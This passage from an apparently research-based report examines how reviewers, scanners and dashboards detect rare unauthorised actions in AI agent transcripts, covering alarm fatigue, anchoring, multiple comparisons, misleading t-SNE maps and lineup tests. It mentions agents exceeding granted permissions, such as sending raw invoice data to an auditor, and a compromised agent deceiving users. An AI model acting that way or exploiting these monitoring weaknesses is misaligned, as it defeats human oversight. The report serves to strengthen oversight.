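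Yanai and Lercher describe this as "almost five times more likely", but the figure compares odds, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood. If 30% of the students with hypotheses had found the gorilla, odds 4.8 times as high would mean that 67% of the others found it, a little over twice the share. The experiment began with 44 students, and the comparison seems to leave out those who never started or soon gave up. The group with hypotheses also had more work to do, so some may have missed the gorilla for lack of time or effort.

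Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, object that finding a gorilla in health data is nothing like scientific discovery. They compare such experiments to a magician's misdirection and say people would presumably find the gorilla if asked to look for something unusual. They also doubt that anyone can explore data without some expectation of what matters. In their reply, *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher defend exploration but accept that it produces many false ideas.

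The objection about relevance is fair, but a general request to look for anything unusual may not be enough. The students with hypotheses were also told to report anything else they found, and Kates and colleagues had asked their physicians for any abnormalities. The students' mistake also differed from the radiologists', because many students with hypotheses never plotted the data and so never had the gorilla on their screens. The student experiment is therefore better evidence about which charts reviewers think to open than about what they notice in an open chart.

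### Too many false flags

Only about five of the scanner's 205 flags in the invented set are real. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flag would need 34 hours to check them all, and would see roughly 40 false alarms for every real one. People who receive many false alarms may start to ignore or silence the real ones, a problem that hospital staff call alarm fatigue.

Research on security warnings shows a similar loss of attention. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app, and people accepted consent requests that looked like familiar boilerplate. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to warnings that are repeated over time. These findings don't show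 how quickly responses to true warnings decline as false ones accumulate, so a designer can't use them to work out how many false flags a reviewer will tolerate.

Something similar seems to happen with coding agents, which often ask the user for permission before acting. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the requests were uninformative, typically showing a command but not its effect on the user's files. Reports of trouble over-represent cases where approval failed, so these counts don't show how often approval works.

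Reviewers who approve fewer actions by hand may still be overseeing the agent just as much. In usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver work, so a dashboard shouldn't present a high approval rate as evidence that they trust the agent.

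### When the label comes first

Reviewers often see a scanner's verdict before they see the transcript. This can cause anchoring, in which a person's judgement stays too close to the first answer they saw. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review for radiologists, lists anchoring on a first impression and stopping after the first finding among the causes of missed cancers. A scanner could encourage reviewers to stop early by taking them straight to a minor fault.

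*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes how this could distort a check of automatic labels. One of its authors reviewed 90 agent transcripts with the labels visible, and for 67 of them confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question separately. The reviewer and the labels agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 67 out of 67 cases, all of them one-step confirmations. As the paper acknowledges, perfect agreement reached this way is weak evidence that the labels were right, though they may well have been.

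Agreement can also look high because the behaviour is rare. When the reviewer judged whether agents had really verified their work, 75 of 81 answers were "no". A detector that always answered "no" would have agreed with the reviewer 93% of the time without finding any cases of real verification.

Blind review avoids the first problem. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked 30 transcripts without seeing the automatic judge's verdict or the model's name. The checker sometimes disagreed with the judge, including over whether certain file edits counted as the behaviour in question. The paper attributes that disagreement to the checker misreading the definition, but it still showed that people could read the definition in more than one way. Someone who had seen the verdict first might have accepted it.

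Machine summaries can have a similar effect. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they read long lists of an agent's steps. Summaries shortened the lists but could hide errors. A new interface for navigating the details made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. *DiLLS* (2026) tested layered summaries of agent behaviour, and participants' average confidence in their findings also rose, from 3.42 to 4.50. A developer who chooses a dashboard by asking reviewers how confident they feel could therefore pick one that makes them overconfident.

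### Experiments with agent actions

Hossain and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests of how a display affects decisions about agents. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an agent, half of them unsafe. Some were unsafe only because of earlier steps. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice data into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. Each group of 20 people used a different display:

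| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with related steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

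Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference between the last two displays runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display. The organised display also relies on software to find the combined effect. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of violations, so reviewers would get no warning from it about the rest.

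If blocking an unsafe request counts as a hit and blocking a harmless one as a false alarm, d′ was about 1.3 with the simplest display and 1.8 with the best. So a better display can make people better at recognising dangerous acts, as well as more cautious. But half of the requests were unsafe, so these people had good reason to be suspicious. Suppose unsafe requests became rare, and people using the best display blocked only 2% of harmless requests instead of 14%. With the same d′, they would approve about 61% of the unsafe ones.

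No experiment found so far measures how often people catch a dangerous act that occurs in only one of hundreds or thousands of agent transcripts. Other recent studies answer different questions. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them. The evaluation of *TraceView* (2026), a tool for viewing the steps of agents that repair software, asked five researchers whether the display was clear and useful, but did not test whether they could find errors. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), seventeen developers interviewed for another study described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb, not full review.

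### From scans to transcripts

The research on scans and baggage probably applies best to the dashboard itself, because looking for one dark cell in a heat map or one odd spike in a line chart is a visual search, like looking for a weapon in an image of a bag. Reading a transcript is less similar, because the reviewer has to understand a sequence of actions and can reread passages or search for a word. The higher threshold for saying "yes" could still apply to transcripts, since it affects judgement as well as vision. Caruso and colleagues found this higher threshold in searches of letters, objects, baggage and medical images, but their analysis did not include reading.

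Feedback may matter more than the difference between pictures and text. The threshold shifted more when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, and a log reviewer seldom learns that so quickly. Without feedback, the shift can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people classified items one at a time. As one category became rarer, people began to include borderline items they would previously have left out. A log reviewer who stopped finding serious violations might also start to report trivial ones, and a chart of reported violations would stay level while the model improved. But in the mammography study, radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare, even though screening rarely provides immediate feedback.

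The base rate also limits the comparison. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, far above the 0.03% in the invented set. A scanner raises the prevalence to about 2.3% among the transcripts it flags, which is within that range. If reviewers missed 30% of the real cases in the flagged transcripts, the share that the radiologists missed in the clinic, they would confirm an average of 3.4 of the six unauthorised actions.

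## How does a dashboard turn noise into a pattern?

Suppose a dashboard shows the invented set as a grid of 100 cells, one for each model-task pair, and prints the number of flagged transcripts in each cell. If the scanner wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, a harmless cell of 200 runs will contain two false flags on average, but about 1.6 of the 99 harmless cells will contain six or more by chance. The scanner catches 80% of real cases, so the cell with the six unauthorised actions will average 6.7 flags, of which 4.8 are real and 1.9 are false. A reviewer who sees seven flags in a cell can't tell from the grid alone whether it contains the unauthorised actions.

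More scanners make this worse. With 15 scanners, each looking for a different behaviour with a 1% false-alarm rate, the dashboard has 1,500 cells, and about 24 harmless ones will reach six flags. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The more places someone looks for something unusual, the more likely they are to find it by chance.

### Stricter thresholds and what they miss

The obvious response is to require more flags before taking a cell seriously:

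| Flags required | Harmless cells that reach it, 1 scanner | Harmless cells that reach it, 15 scanners | Chance that the dangerous cell reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6 | 24 | 77% |
| 7 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 54% |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 14% |
| 11 | 0.0007 | 0.01 | 2% |

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. With one scanner, the grid has 100 cells, so keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% means testing each cell at 0.05%. A cell then needs nine flags to count as an anomaly. With 15 scanners, there are 1,500 cells and each needs eleven flags. The reviewer would rarely see a false alarm at these thresholds, but would miss the dangerous cell 86% of the time with one scanner and 98% of the time with 15.

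The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among all findings, not the chance of making even one. It uses p-values, each of which is the chance of a result at least as extreme if nothing unusual is going on. The analyst ranks the p-values of all m comparisons from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k that satisfies:

p-value at rank k ≤ (k / m) × q

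Here q is the acceptable share of false findings, and the analyst accepts the first k results. If many cells are dangerous, k is large and the test is easier to pass. But if only one cell stands out, k is 1 and the test is as strict as Bonferroni's, so the procedure helps least with an isolated problem.

A better scanner helps more than either correction. If the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, a cell needs only four flags to pass the Bonferroni test on 100 cells, and the dangerous cell has a 92% chance of getting at least four.

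A reviewer who only wants to know which transcripts to read may not need a correction. The 15 scanners raise about 3,000 false flags, but the cells with at least six flags contain only about 160 flagged transcripts. Reading those would take 26 hours at ten minutes each, and there is a 77% chance that these cells include the dangerous one, where most of the flags are real. Corrections matter when someone wants to use the grid as evidence that a model is dangerous.

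### Small cells and lucky reruns

Few real grids have the same number of runs in every cell. Suppose half the cells contain only ten runs each. A single false flag gives such a cell a rate of 10%, and about five of the 50 small cells will have at least one. The dangerous cell, with 200 runs, has a flag rate of about 3.4%. If the dashboard sorts cells by rate, about five harmless cells will usually rank above it. Printing the number of runs beside each rate would at least warn the reviewer that the highest rates come from very few runs.

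The cell with the most flags also tends to have fewer on the next run, an effect called regression to the mean. On the even grid, the harmless cell with the most flags will typically have about six. If the developer changes the model's instructions and runs the task again, that cell will have two flags on average, so the change will seem to have removed two thirds of the problem even if it did nothing.

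Rerunning the task unchanged is therefore a useful check. A harmless cell has a 1.6% chance of reaching six flags again, while the dangerous model's cell has about a two-in-three chance if the model keeps misbehaving in 3% of its runs.

A rerun can't remove a systematic error, though. Suppose ordinary work on one task looks suspicious, so the scanner wrongly flags 4% of those runs. Each of the four models will average eight false flags on that task in every rerun. The calculations above assume the same false-alarm rate in every cell, so a real grid could easily have more false hot spots than calculated.

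### How often people report noise

People exploring data make many comparisons without counting them. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured how often this leads to false claims. They generated the data so that they would know which relationships were real. Each of 28 students received a different data set, about either online shoppers or people's sleep, with 300 or 1,000 records. The software paired the attributes at random and made the two in each pair correlated, so a shopping data set with 12 attributes had six real relationships among 66 possible pairs.

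The students had up to 15 minutes to draw and filter charts, and had to write down "any reliable observations". Zgraggen's thesis *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018), which includes the study, explains how the researchers scored the answers. They excluded six claims, for example because a student had relied on outside knowledge or misread the display, leaving 155. They checked about 70% of these against the relationships built into the data and tested the others, such as claims about the average age of a group, on 100 million new records from the same model.

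On average, 62.5% of a student's claims were false. For claims that a pattern existed, such as a correlation, the average was 73.8%. Claims that two things were unrelated were nearly always right.

These rates partly reflect how few real relationships the data contained. Someone who picked two shopping attributes at random and claimed they were correlated would be wrong 91% of the time. The study is good evidence that people report noise as a finding, but its percentages don't apply to other data, and none of the students was reviewing AI logs.

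The researchers then converted the claims into statistical tests, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a 5% threshold. When they tested each claim on the data the student had already seen, 11% of the accepted findings were false, compared with 4.6% on new data. The first test was biased because the students had chosen their claims after seeing the chance variation in the same data.

The researchers also tried to correct for comparisons students had made but not reported. They showed the students recordings of their sessions, overlaid with eye-tracking data, and asked what they had been comparing. This revealed 620 unreported comparisons, four for every reported claim. Including them in the correction brought the false share down to 6.2% without any new data. A dashboard that saves only the charts a reviewer found interesting wouldn't have the information needed for this correction.

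In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) object that the students had no incentive to be cautious and that their charts did not show uncertainty. The researchers gave 180 online participants panels of 12, 16 or 20 charts, each showing the profits of 20 of a region's 200 stores. Participants had to mark the regions where the average store was profitable. They earned 50 points for each correct mark and lost 150 for each wrong one. Leaving a region unmarked lost them 40 points if it was profitable and earned them 10 if it was not. Under this scoring, it was worth marking a region only if the chance that it was profitable exceeded 64%.

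When the charts showed the average with a confidence interval, 39% of the marks were wrong, compared with 34% when they showed a curve of the uncertainty in the average. A rule that tested every region separately with no correction was wrong about 45% of the time, and people who saw only a dot for each store did worse than that. Sarma and colleagues compare their results with the "60%" in the earlier study, but that number includes every kind of false claim. The earlier study's matching figure is 73.8%, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

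Showing uncertainty also made people miss more of the profitable regions. That was a reasonable trade under these payoffs, but someone monitoring for dangerous acts might accept more false alarms in order to miss less. As Sarma and colleagues point out, investigating a few false alarms can do much less harm than missing an important event.

*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) proposes that the software correct for the number of tests, because a user can test many hypotheses in a few clicks. Zgraggen describes a prototype that does this with a "risk gauge". When a user filters a chart, the software tests whether the filtered group differs from the whole data set and adds the result to a list. It uses a method called α-investing, which starts with a budget for errors, uses some of it on each test and adds some back with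 each discovery. The user doesn't have to decide in advance how many tests to run.

It is hard to tell what a user is comparing. Someone looking at two histograms could be comparing their averages, spreads or shapes, and each comparison needs a different test. In a preliminary experiment, a simple classifier that used students' spoken remarks identified the type of comparison only 68% of the time.

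### Forking paths

An analyst can produce a false pattern even if they draw only one chart. Suppose they look through the transcripts, notice that one model seems evasive, and then write a definition of evasiveness based on what they saw. They run only one test, but they would have written a different definition if they had noticed a different model. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

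Reviewing transcripts with language models creates many such choices. Pilditch and colleagues list the judge model that assigns the labels, the rubric it follows, the unit of analysis and the statistics the analyst calculates from the labels. Three judges, three rubrics and three units would give 27 versions of a chart. If each had an independent 5% chance of showing a false difference between two models, there would be a 75% chance that at least one did. The real chance would be lower, because all 27 versions use the same transcripts, but it could still be far above 5%.

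The unit of analysis can reverse a result. Suppose model A retries a forbidden command 40 times in one run, while model B tries one once in each of ten runs. If both models make the same number of tool calls, model A has four times as many violations per call, but model B has ten times as many runs with a violation. Charting either measure would be defensible, so an analyst who picks the more striking one may not notice that they have made a choice.

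Transect, the review tool that Pilditch and colleagues built, reduces this freedom by asking users to define the labels for a whole family of evaluations and saving the judge's settings. Users can also rename a category while keeping its definition. If the labels then change, the original result depended partly on the name. The tool can run one judge several times or compare several judges, but judges that share a misunderstanding will agree with each other, so, as Pilditch and colleagues caution, agreement doesn't show that a label is correct.

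Dubois and colleagues recommend exploring logs by hand and with scanners, but say that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence. An analyst could explore half of the transcripts and test any pattern they find on the other half. This works well for common behaviour, but with only six unauthorised actions, each half would contain about three, so a real problem could easily fail the test.

### Maps of transcripts

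Some displays show each item as a dot on a two-dimensional map, with similar items close together. To map transcripts, a language model first turns each one into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. A method such as t-SNE or UMAP then reduces each list to a position on the screen. The shapes and positions of the resulting clusters depend heavily on the method, even though the clusters look like distinct kinds of behaviour.

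For every transcript i, t-SNE calculates how strongly each other transcript j counts as its neighbour:

neighbour weight = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two embeddings, and the sum covers every transcript k other than i. The software chooses σᵢ for each transcript so that all of them have about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. It then moves the dots on the map to make their closeness match these weights as well as it can.

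*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that a t-SNE map can make weak clusters look strong. If every squared distance increases by the same amount C, the top and bottom of the fraction t-SNE uses to measure similarity are both multiplied by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels out. Suppose that squared distances are 1 within two groups and 4 between them, so members of different groups are twice as far apart as members of the same group. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 104, so members of different groups are only about 1.5% further apart than members of the same group, but both data sets have the same t-SNE maps.

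Bergam and colleagues proved that a map can show perfectly separated clusters even when the data has almost no separation. For gene data from 2,638 cells, they also constructed a second data set with much weaker clusters but a nearly indistinguishable map. The second set was artificial, so the example doesn't show how often real maps mislead. But when points have very many dimensions, the distances between them are often nearly equal, and small changes can then greatly alter the map.

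Outliers are a bigger concern for anyone looking for rare dangerous acts. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't place one point very far from all the others, however extreme it is in the data. In their experiments on artificial and real data, the method often absorbed distant outliers into ordinary clusters. The perplexity setting, which controls roughly how many neighbours t-SNE gives each point, helps explain why. At a perplexity of 30, each of the six transcripts with an unauthorised action gets about 30 neighbours. Only five of those can be transcripts like it, so the other 25 or so must be harmless ones, which pull it towards them.

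The relative positions and sizes of clusters in t-SNE and UMAP maps may also not match the original data, according to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025). A large island may therefore not represent a more varied behaviour than a small one. UMAP can produce different maps from the same data and settings. In an example from *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), points from one class lie between points from another in one map but not in a second.

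These maps are still useful for finding things to read. Earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues cite, show that t-SNE separates clusters that are compact and far apart in the data. In their own gene example, both data sets had the same order of distances, so each cell had the same nearest neighbours in both, even though the clusters differed in strength. A reviewer who opens five transcripts from each island may discover a behaviour that no scanner was set up to detect, and if an island means nothing, they lose only the time spent reading five transcripts. After finding one dangerous transcript, they should search for similar ones using the original embeddings, because the map may have placed some of them far away.

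### Patterns made by the labeller

A scanner's biases can also create patterns. For example, a scanner that tends to flag longer transcripts can make a wordy model look more dangerous. Scanners can also report content that isn't in the transcript. If the scanner has to quote a passage with every flag, ordinary software can catch some of these errors by checking whether the quoted words appear in the transcript, but it can't check whether the scanner interpreted them correctly.

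Scores that bunch at certain values can look like distinct types of behaviour. Suppose three judges each give nearly every transcript either 1 or 8, and the dashboard plots their average. Most averages will be close to 1, 3.3, 5.7 or 8, so the histogram will have four peaks. A reviewer might interpret the middle two as two kinds of moderately risky behaviour, when they come from transcripts on which the judges disagreed.

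Labels can also describe something other than what the reviewer assumes. Transect classifies sub-agents by the instructions the main agent gave them, and Pilditch and colleagues note that a sub-agent may have done something else. A chart of these labels could show that an agent assigned ten sub-agents to check its results, but not whether any of them did.

Changing the scanner can create a sudden trend. If a developer replaces a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts with one that flags 2%, the total number of flags in the invented set will rise from about 205 to 405, even though the models under review have not changed. The number of harmless cells with at least six flags will rise from about 1.6 to 21. An update to the model behind the judge could have the same effect without the developer deciding to change the judge.

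### Where a false pattern starts

McNutt and colleagues call plausible but misleading charts "mirages" and sort their causes into four stages: curating (collecting and combining the data), wrangling (cleaning, filtering and summarising it), visualising (drawing the chart) and reading (interpreting the chart).

The paper's main example is a chart of the world's energy use, which seems to fall sharply in 2012. The fall comes from the curating stage, because the data set has far fewer records for 2012 than for earlier years. An analyst might try to fix this at the wrangling stage by plotting the average per country instead of the total. Energy use then seems to rise sharply, because the countries with 2012 records are mostly rich ones that use more energy.

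The same thing could happen with AI logs. Suppose a developer runs 800 routine tasks and 200 hacking tasks each week, and a scanner flags 1% of the routine runs and 6% of the hacking runs. A normal week has 20 flags, a rate of 2%. If only the hacking runs have reached the dashboard by Friday, it will show 12 flags and a rate of 6%. The number of flags has fallen by 40% and the rate has tripled, but the models' behaviour hasn't changed.

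Each stage can produce an apparent jump in flags, so a reviewer who sees one has several things to check:

| Stage | Possible cause of the jump | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Curating | Logging resumed after a gap, or the software recorded some runs twice | Compare the number and mix of recorded runs before and after |
| Wrangling | A new judge flags more harmless transcripts | Run the old and new judges on the same transcripts |
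| Visualising | A shortened axis makes a small rise look large | Redraw the chart from zero |
| Reading | The reviewer noticed the one line out of 100 that rose | Count the lines they looked at |

Timelines also need checking, because what looks like a dense burst of flags may have taken all day. Transect gives each output from the main agent one step on its horizontal axis, whether the output took a second or an hour. Pilditch and colleagues specify that the axis records order, not elapsed time.

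McNutt and colleagues point out that an error at one stage may not mislead anyone until a later stage. In the weekly example, a bar showing only the 6% flag rate would hide the missing runs, while a chart with separate counts for routine and hacking tasks would show a gap where 800 runs should be.

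## How can a reviewer test whether a visible pattern is real?

A reviewer who sees one dark cell in a heat map needs to know how often chance alone would produce a cell that dark. The reviewer can estimate this by redrawing the chart many times from data in which any real pattern has been destroyed, usually by shuffling. Statisticians call each of these charts a null plot and the general approach graphical inference.

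Astronomers used this idea in 1954 to test a theory of how galaxies cluster. They placed about 2,700 imaginary galaxies using printed tables of random numbers, drew the result by hand, and compared it with a photographic plate of real ones. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) describes this work and sets out two formal procedures, the Rorschach and the lineup. *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) then presented both to researchers who design charts.

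### The Rorschach

The Rorschach, named after the inkblot test, teaches people what chance looks like. An administrator shows an analyst a series of null plots and asks what they see. Any pattern the analyst reports in a null plot is false, so their false-alarm rate is the share of null plots in which they report one. To keep the analyst alert, the administrator can include the real chart with a known probability. Ideally, neither of them has seen the real chart before.

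Wickham and colleagues give an example of nine histograms of random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, presented as the accuracy of 500 people on nine tasks. It is easy to see patterns in them, such as a peak in accuracy at around 70% on one task. Histograms of such data are less flat than people expect. If each has ten bars, with an average of 50 values per bar, the tallest bar will typically have about 61 values and the shortest about 39.

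A reviewer could practise on grids where every flag is a false alarm. With the 100-cell grid and 1% false-alarm rate used earlier, a reviewer who treats six or more flags in any cell as a sign of trouble would find trouble in 80% of these harmless grids. This exercise measures the reviewer's habits, but it doesn't test any particular chart.

### The lineup

The lineup does test a particular chart. It works like a police lineup, in which a witness tries to pick out a suspect from a group of innocent people:

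1. The analyst states what "no pattern" means, for example that all models are equally likely to get a flag on the same task.
2. They create 19 data sets that fit this statement, by shuffling the real data or by simulation.
3. They draw all 20 charts in the same style and on the same scales, leave out any labels that could identify the real one, and put the real one in a random position.
4. They ask someone who hasn't seen the real chart to pick the one that looks most different, and to explain the choice.

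If the real data has no pattern, it is just another random draw, and the viewer has a one-in-20 chance of picking it. A correct choice therefore has a p-value of 0.05.

The viewer of a lineup doesn't need to know what kind of pattern to look for, which helps with the garden of forking paths. An analyst who sees two clusters and then tests for two clusters ignores the other patterns that might have caught their eye. A lineup viewer can respond to clusters, gaps, outliers or anything else, but can do so in all 20 charts, so the one-in-20 chance of picking the real chart by luck accounts for every pattern they might have noticed.

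Analysts can test themselves if they do it before they see the real chart. Wickham's *Tools for Graphical Inference* describes a software package that creates the null plots and encrypts the position of the real one. Once an analyst has seen the real chart, they may recognise it even if it has no pattern, so they need someone else to judge. Finding someone who hasn't seen it could be difficult for a team that looks at the same dashboard every morning.

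A wrong choice doesn't show that the data has no pattern. The pattern may be too weak to see among the null plots, or the viewer may have noticed something else.

### Adding viewers

One viewer can't produce a p-value below 0.05 without more null plots, and people get tired of comparing them. Asking several people gives stronger evidence. If K people choose independently and there is no real pattern, the chance that at least k of them pick the real chart is:

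P(X ≥ k) = Σ (K choose x) × (1/20)ˣ × (19/20)ᴷ⁻ˣ, summed from x = k to K

With five viewers, there is a 23% chance that at least one picks the real chart by luck, a 2.3% chance that at least two do, and a 0.12% chance that at least three do. (Buja and colleagues print the inequality the wrong way round, as P(X ≤ k), but their worked example fits the formula above.)

Five people's choices from the same lineup aren't fully independent, though, because they all see the same 20 charts. If one chart happens to have an eye-catching feature, several people may pick it for that reason, and sometimes that chart will be the real one. In the extreme case where everyone always picks the same chart, five correct choices are no better evidence than one, with a p-value of 0.05.

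Susan VanderPlas and colleagues proposed an adjustment in 2021, which the appendix to *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* explains. They assume that some charts attract more attention than others even when none has a real pattern. A number called α describes how unequal the charts are. When α is small, a few charts attract most of the choices, and when it is large, all the charts are about equally attractive. For a lineup of 20, the chance that at least c of K people pick the real chart becomes:

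P(C ≥ c) = Σ (K choose x) × B(x + α, K − x + 19α) / B(α, 19α), summed from x = c to K

Here B is the beta function, a standard function in probability theory. These are the results for five viewers:

| Viewers who pick the real chart | Independent viewers | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 0.05% | 1.4% |

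Researchers can estimate α by showing people lineups that contain only null plots and measuring how often they pick the same one. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) used 720 answers to 36 such lineups. Changing the estimate by up to 50% altered few of the paper's conclusions. A dashboard team without an estimate could give each colleague a different set of null plots. This would make the answers less dependent on each other, but not fully independent, because everyone would still see the same real chart.

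### A lineup for evaluation results

Suppose the grid for the invented set has seven flags in its darkest cell. To test whether the models differ, the analyst takes the 800 runs of each task and shuffles the model names among them, leaving each flag attached to its run. This breaks only the link between models and flags, since each model still has 200 runs of each task and each task has the same total number of flags. The analyst does this 19 times, draws the real grid and the 19 shuffled ones with the same colour scale and no model names, and shows them to five colleagues who haven't seen the dashboard.

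The result depends heavily on the scanner. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, about 40% of the shuffled grids will contain a cell with at least seven flags. Seven or eight of the 19 null plots will then have a cell as dark as the one in the real grid, so the colleagues will have little reason to pick the real grid, even though it contains a real problem.

If the scanner wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless runs, the affected cell will have about five flags, and only one or two in 100 shuffled grids will have a cell with that many. Most viewers would then probably pick the real grid if the colour scale made the cell easy to see.

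Suppose someone has read the transcripts and confirmed all six unauthorised actions. Shuffling would give all six to the same model only about once in 1,100 tries. A computer can calculate this probability without any viewers, and it is much stronger evidence than one person's correct choice. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (2014) notes that analysts would not use a lineup when a standard test is available. Lineups are more useful for patterns that are hard to express as one number, such as an odd shape in a timeline or clusters on a map of transcripts.

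### What to shuffle

Different ways of shuffling answer different questions:

| What the analyst shuffles | What every null plot keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Model names among the runs of each task | The number of flags for each task | Do models differ on the same task? |
| Flags among all 20,000 runs | Only the total number of flags | Are flags spread evenly across the whole grid? |
| Whole cells among the models, within each task | The number of flags in each cell | Does one model have the darkest cells on many tasks? |
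| Dates among one model's runs of one task | That model's number of flags on that task | Did the model's behaviour change over time? |

An analyst who shuffles whole cells could not detect a single dark cell, because it would appear in all 20 charts, in different places.

A bad choice of what to shuffle can also make the real chart stand out for an irrelevant reason. In the earlier example, the scanner misreads ordinary work on one task, so that task's cells average eight false flags instead of two. If the analyst shuffles flags among all 20,000 runs, only the real grid will have a dark column, and everyone will pick it. The column reflects more than chance, but it comes from the scanner's errors on that task rather than from a misbehaving model. If the analyst instead shuffles model names within each task, all 20 grids will have the dark column, so it can't affect which grid people pick.

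Shuffling units that are too small causes a similar problem. Buja and colleagues tested whether wages changed differently with experience for three racial groups, using data with between one and 13 measurements per person. They shuffled the group labels between people, which kept each person's measurements together. Messages from the same agent run are also related. If a grid counts 40 flagged messages from a single run, shuffling the messages separately would spread them over four models. The real grid would then stand out because of that one run, even if the models were equally likely to have such a run. Shuffling whole runs avoids this.

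Simulated data can be unrealistic in ways unrelated to the question being tested. In another example from Buja and colleagues, the null plots are histograms of values drawn from a bell curve, and the real chart shows 244 restaurant tips. The real chart stands out because the tips are lopsided and have peaks at whole and half dollars. Picking it out would therefore be poor evidence that the three outliers in the data were unusual. Bunched scores from a language model could cause the same problem. Asking viewers why they chose a chart helps show which feature they noticed.

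Good null plots preserve harmless features of the real data. In the noisy grid, for example, cells with only ten runs often had high flag rates by chance. If the analyst keeps the number of runs in each cell the same, the null plots will also have cells with high flag rates, and viewers can see that chance alone can produce them.

Shuffling dates also needs enough data. Buja and colleagues placed a plot of the real daily returns on HSBC's shares among seven plots of the same returns in shuffled order. They expected readers to struggle to pick out the real plot when the data covered only 2005, a calm year. The real plot was easier to recognise when the data covered 1998 to 2005, because large price swings clustered around crises in 1998 and 2001. Similarly, a reviewer who tested only a quiet month could miss bursts of misbehaviour that would be obvious over a year.

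### Repeating the search

The null data also has to go through the same steps as the real data. Buja and colleagues show why, using data on 3,571 genes from 72 leukaemia patients. Their software searched for the two-dimensional view that best separated three types of the disease. They then shuffled the disease labels and repeated the search for each null plot. Most of the null plots also showed separate groups, because with so many genes and so few patients the software could nearly always find a view that separated the groups. The real data had the clearest separation, so some of that separation was probably real, but a person who saw only the real plot would have overestimated it.

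Transcript embeddings have so many dimensions that software searching for a view that separates six dangerous transcripts from a few hundred harmless ones will probably find one, even if the six have nothing in common.

A lineup accounts for the many patterns a reviewer might notice within one chart, but not for the other charts they looked at before choosing it. Suppose a reviewer looks at grids from 15 scanners and makes a lineup from the most striking one. If the null plots are ordinary shuffled grids from that scanner, the real grid is more likely to stand out even if its pattern is due to chance, because the reviewer chose it for looking unusual. For a fair comparison, the analyst would have to make each null plot by shuffling the data for all 15 scanners and choosing the most striking grid.

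### How well people read lineups

*Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2013) compared lineups with standard tests in linear regression, which predicts one quantity from others. Li and colleagues report that, in models with up to two predictors, people detected a single predictor's effect about as well as a t-test did. When contaminated data broke the t-test's assumptions, people did much better. This makes lineups useful for messy data, but Majumder and colleagues did not expect them to match a suitable standard test in general.

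Li and colleagues ran a larger experiment with residual plots. A residual is the difference between an actual value and the value a regression predicts. If the regression fits well, a plot of the residuals is a shapeless cloud. A curve in the cloud means the regression has missed part of the relationship, and an uneven spread means its errors are larger for some predictions than for others.

In all, 443 people recruited online made 7,974 judgements of 1,152 lineups. The main comparison with standard tests used data sets that all had a built-in fault, although some of the faults were very small. With a 5% threshold for both methods, these were the shares of faults detected:

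| Fault | Standard test | Viewers of lineups |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | 69% | 32% |
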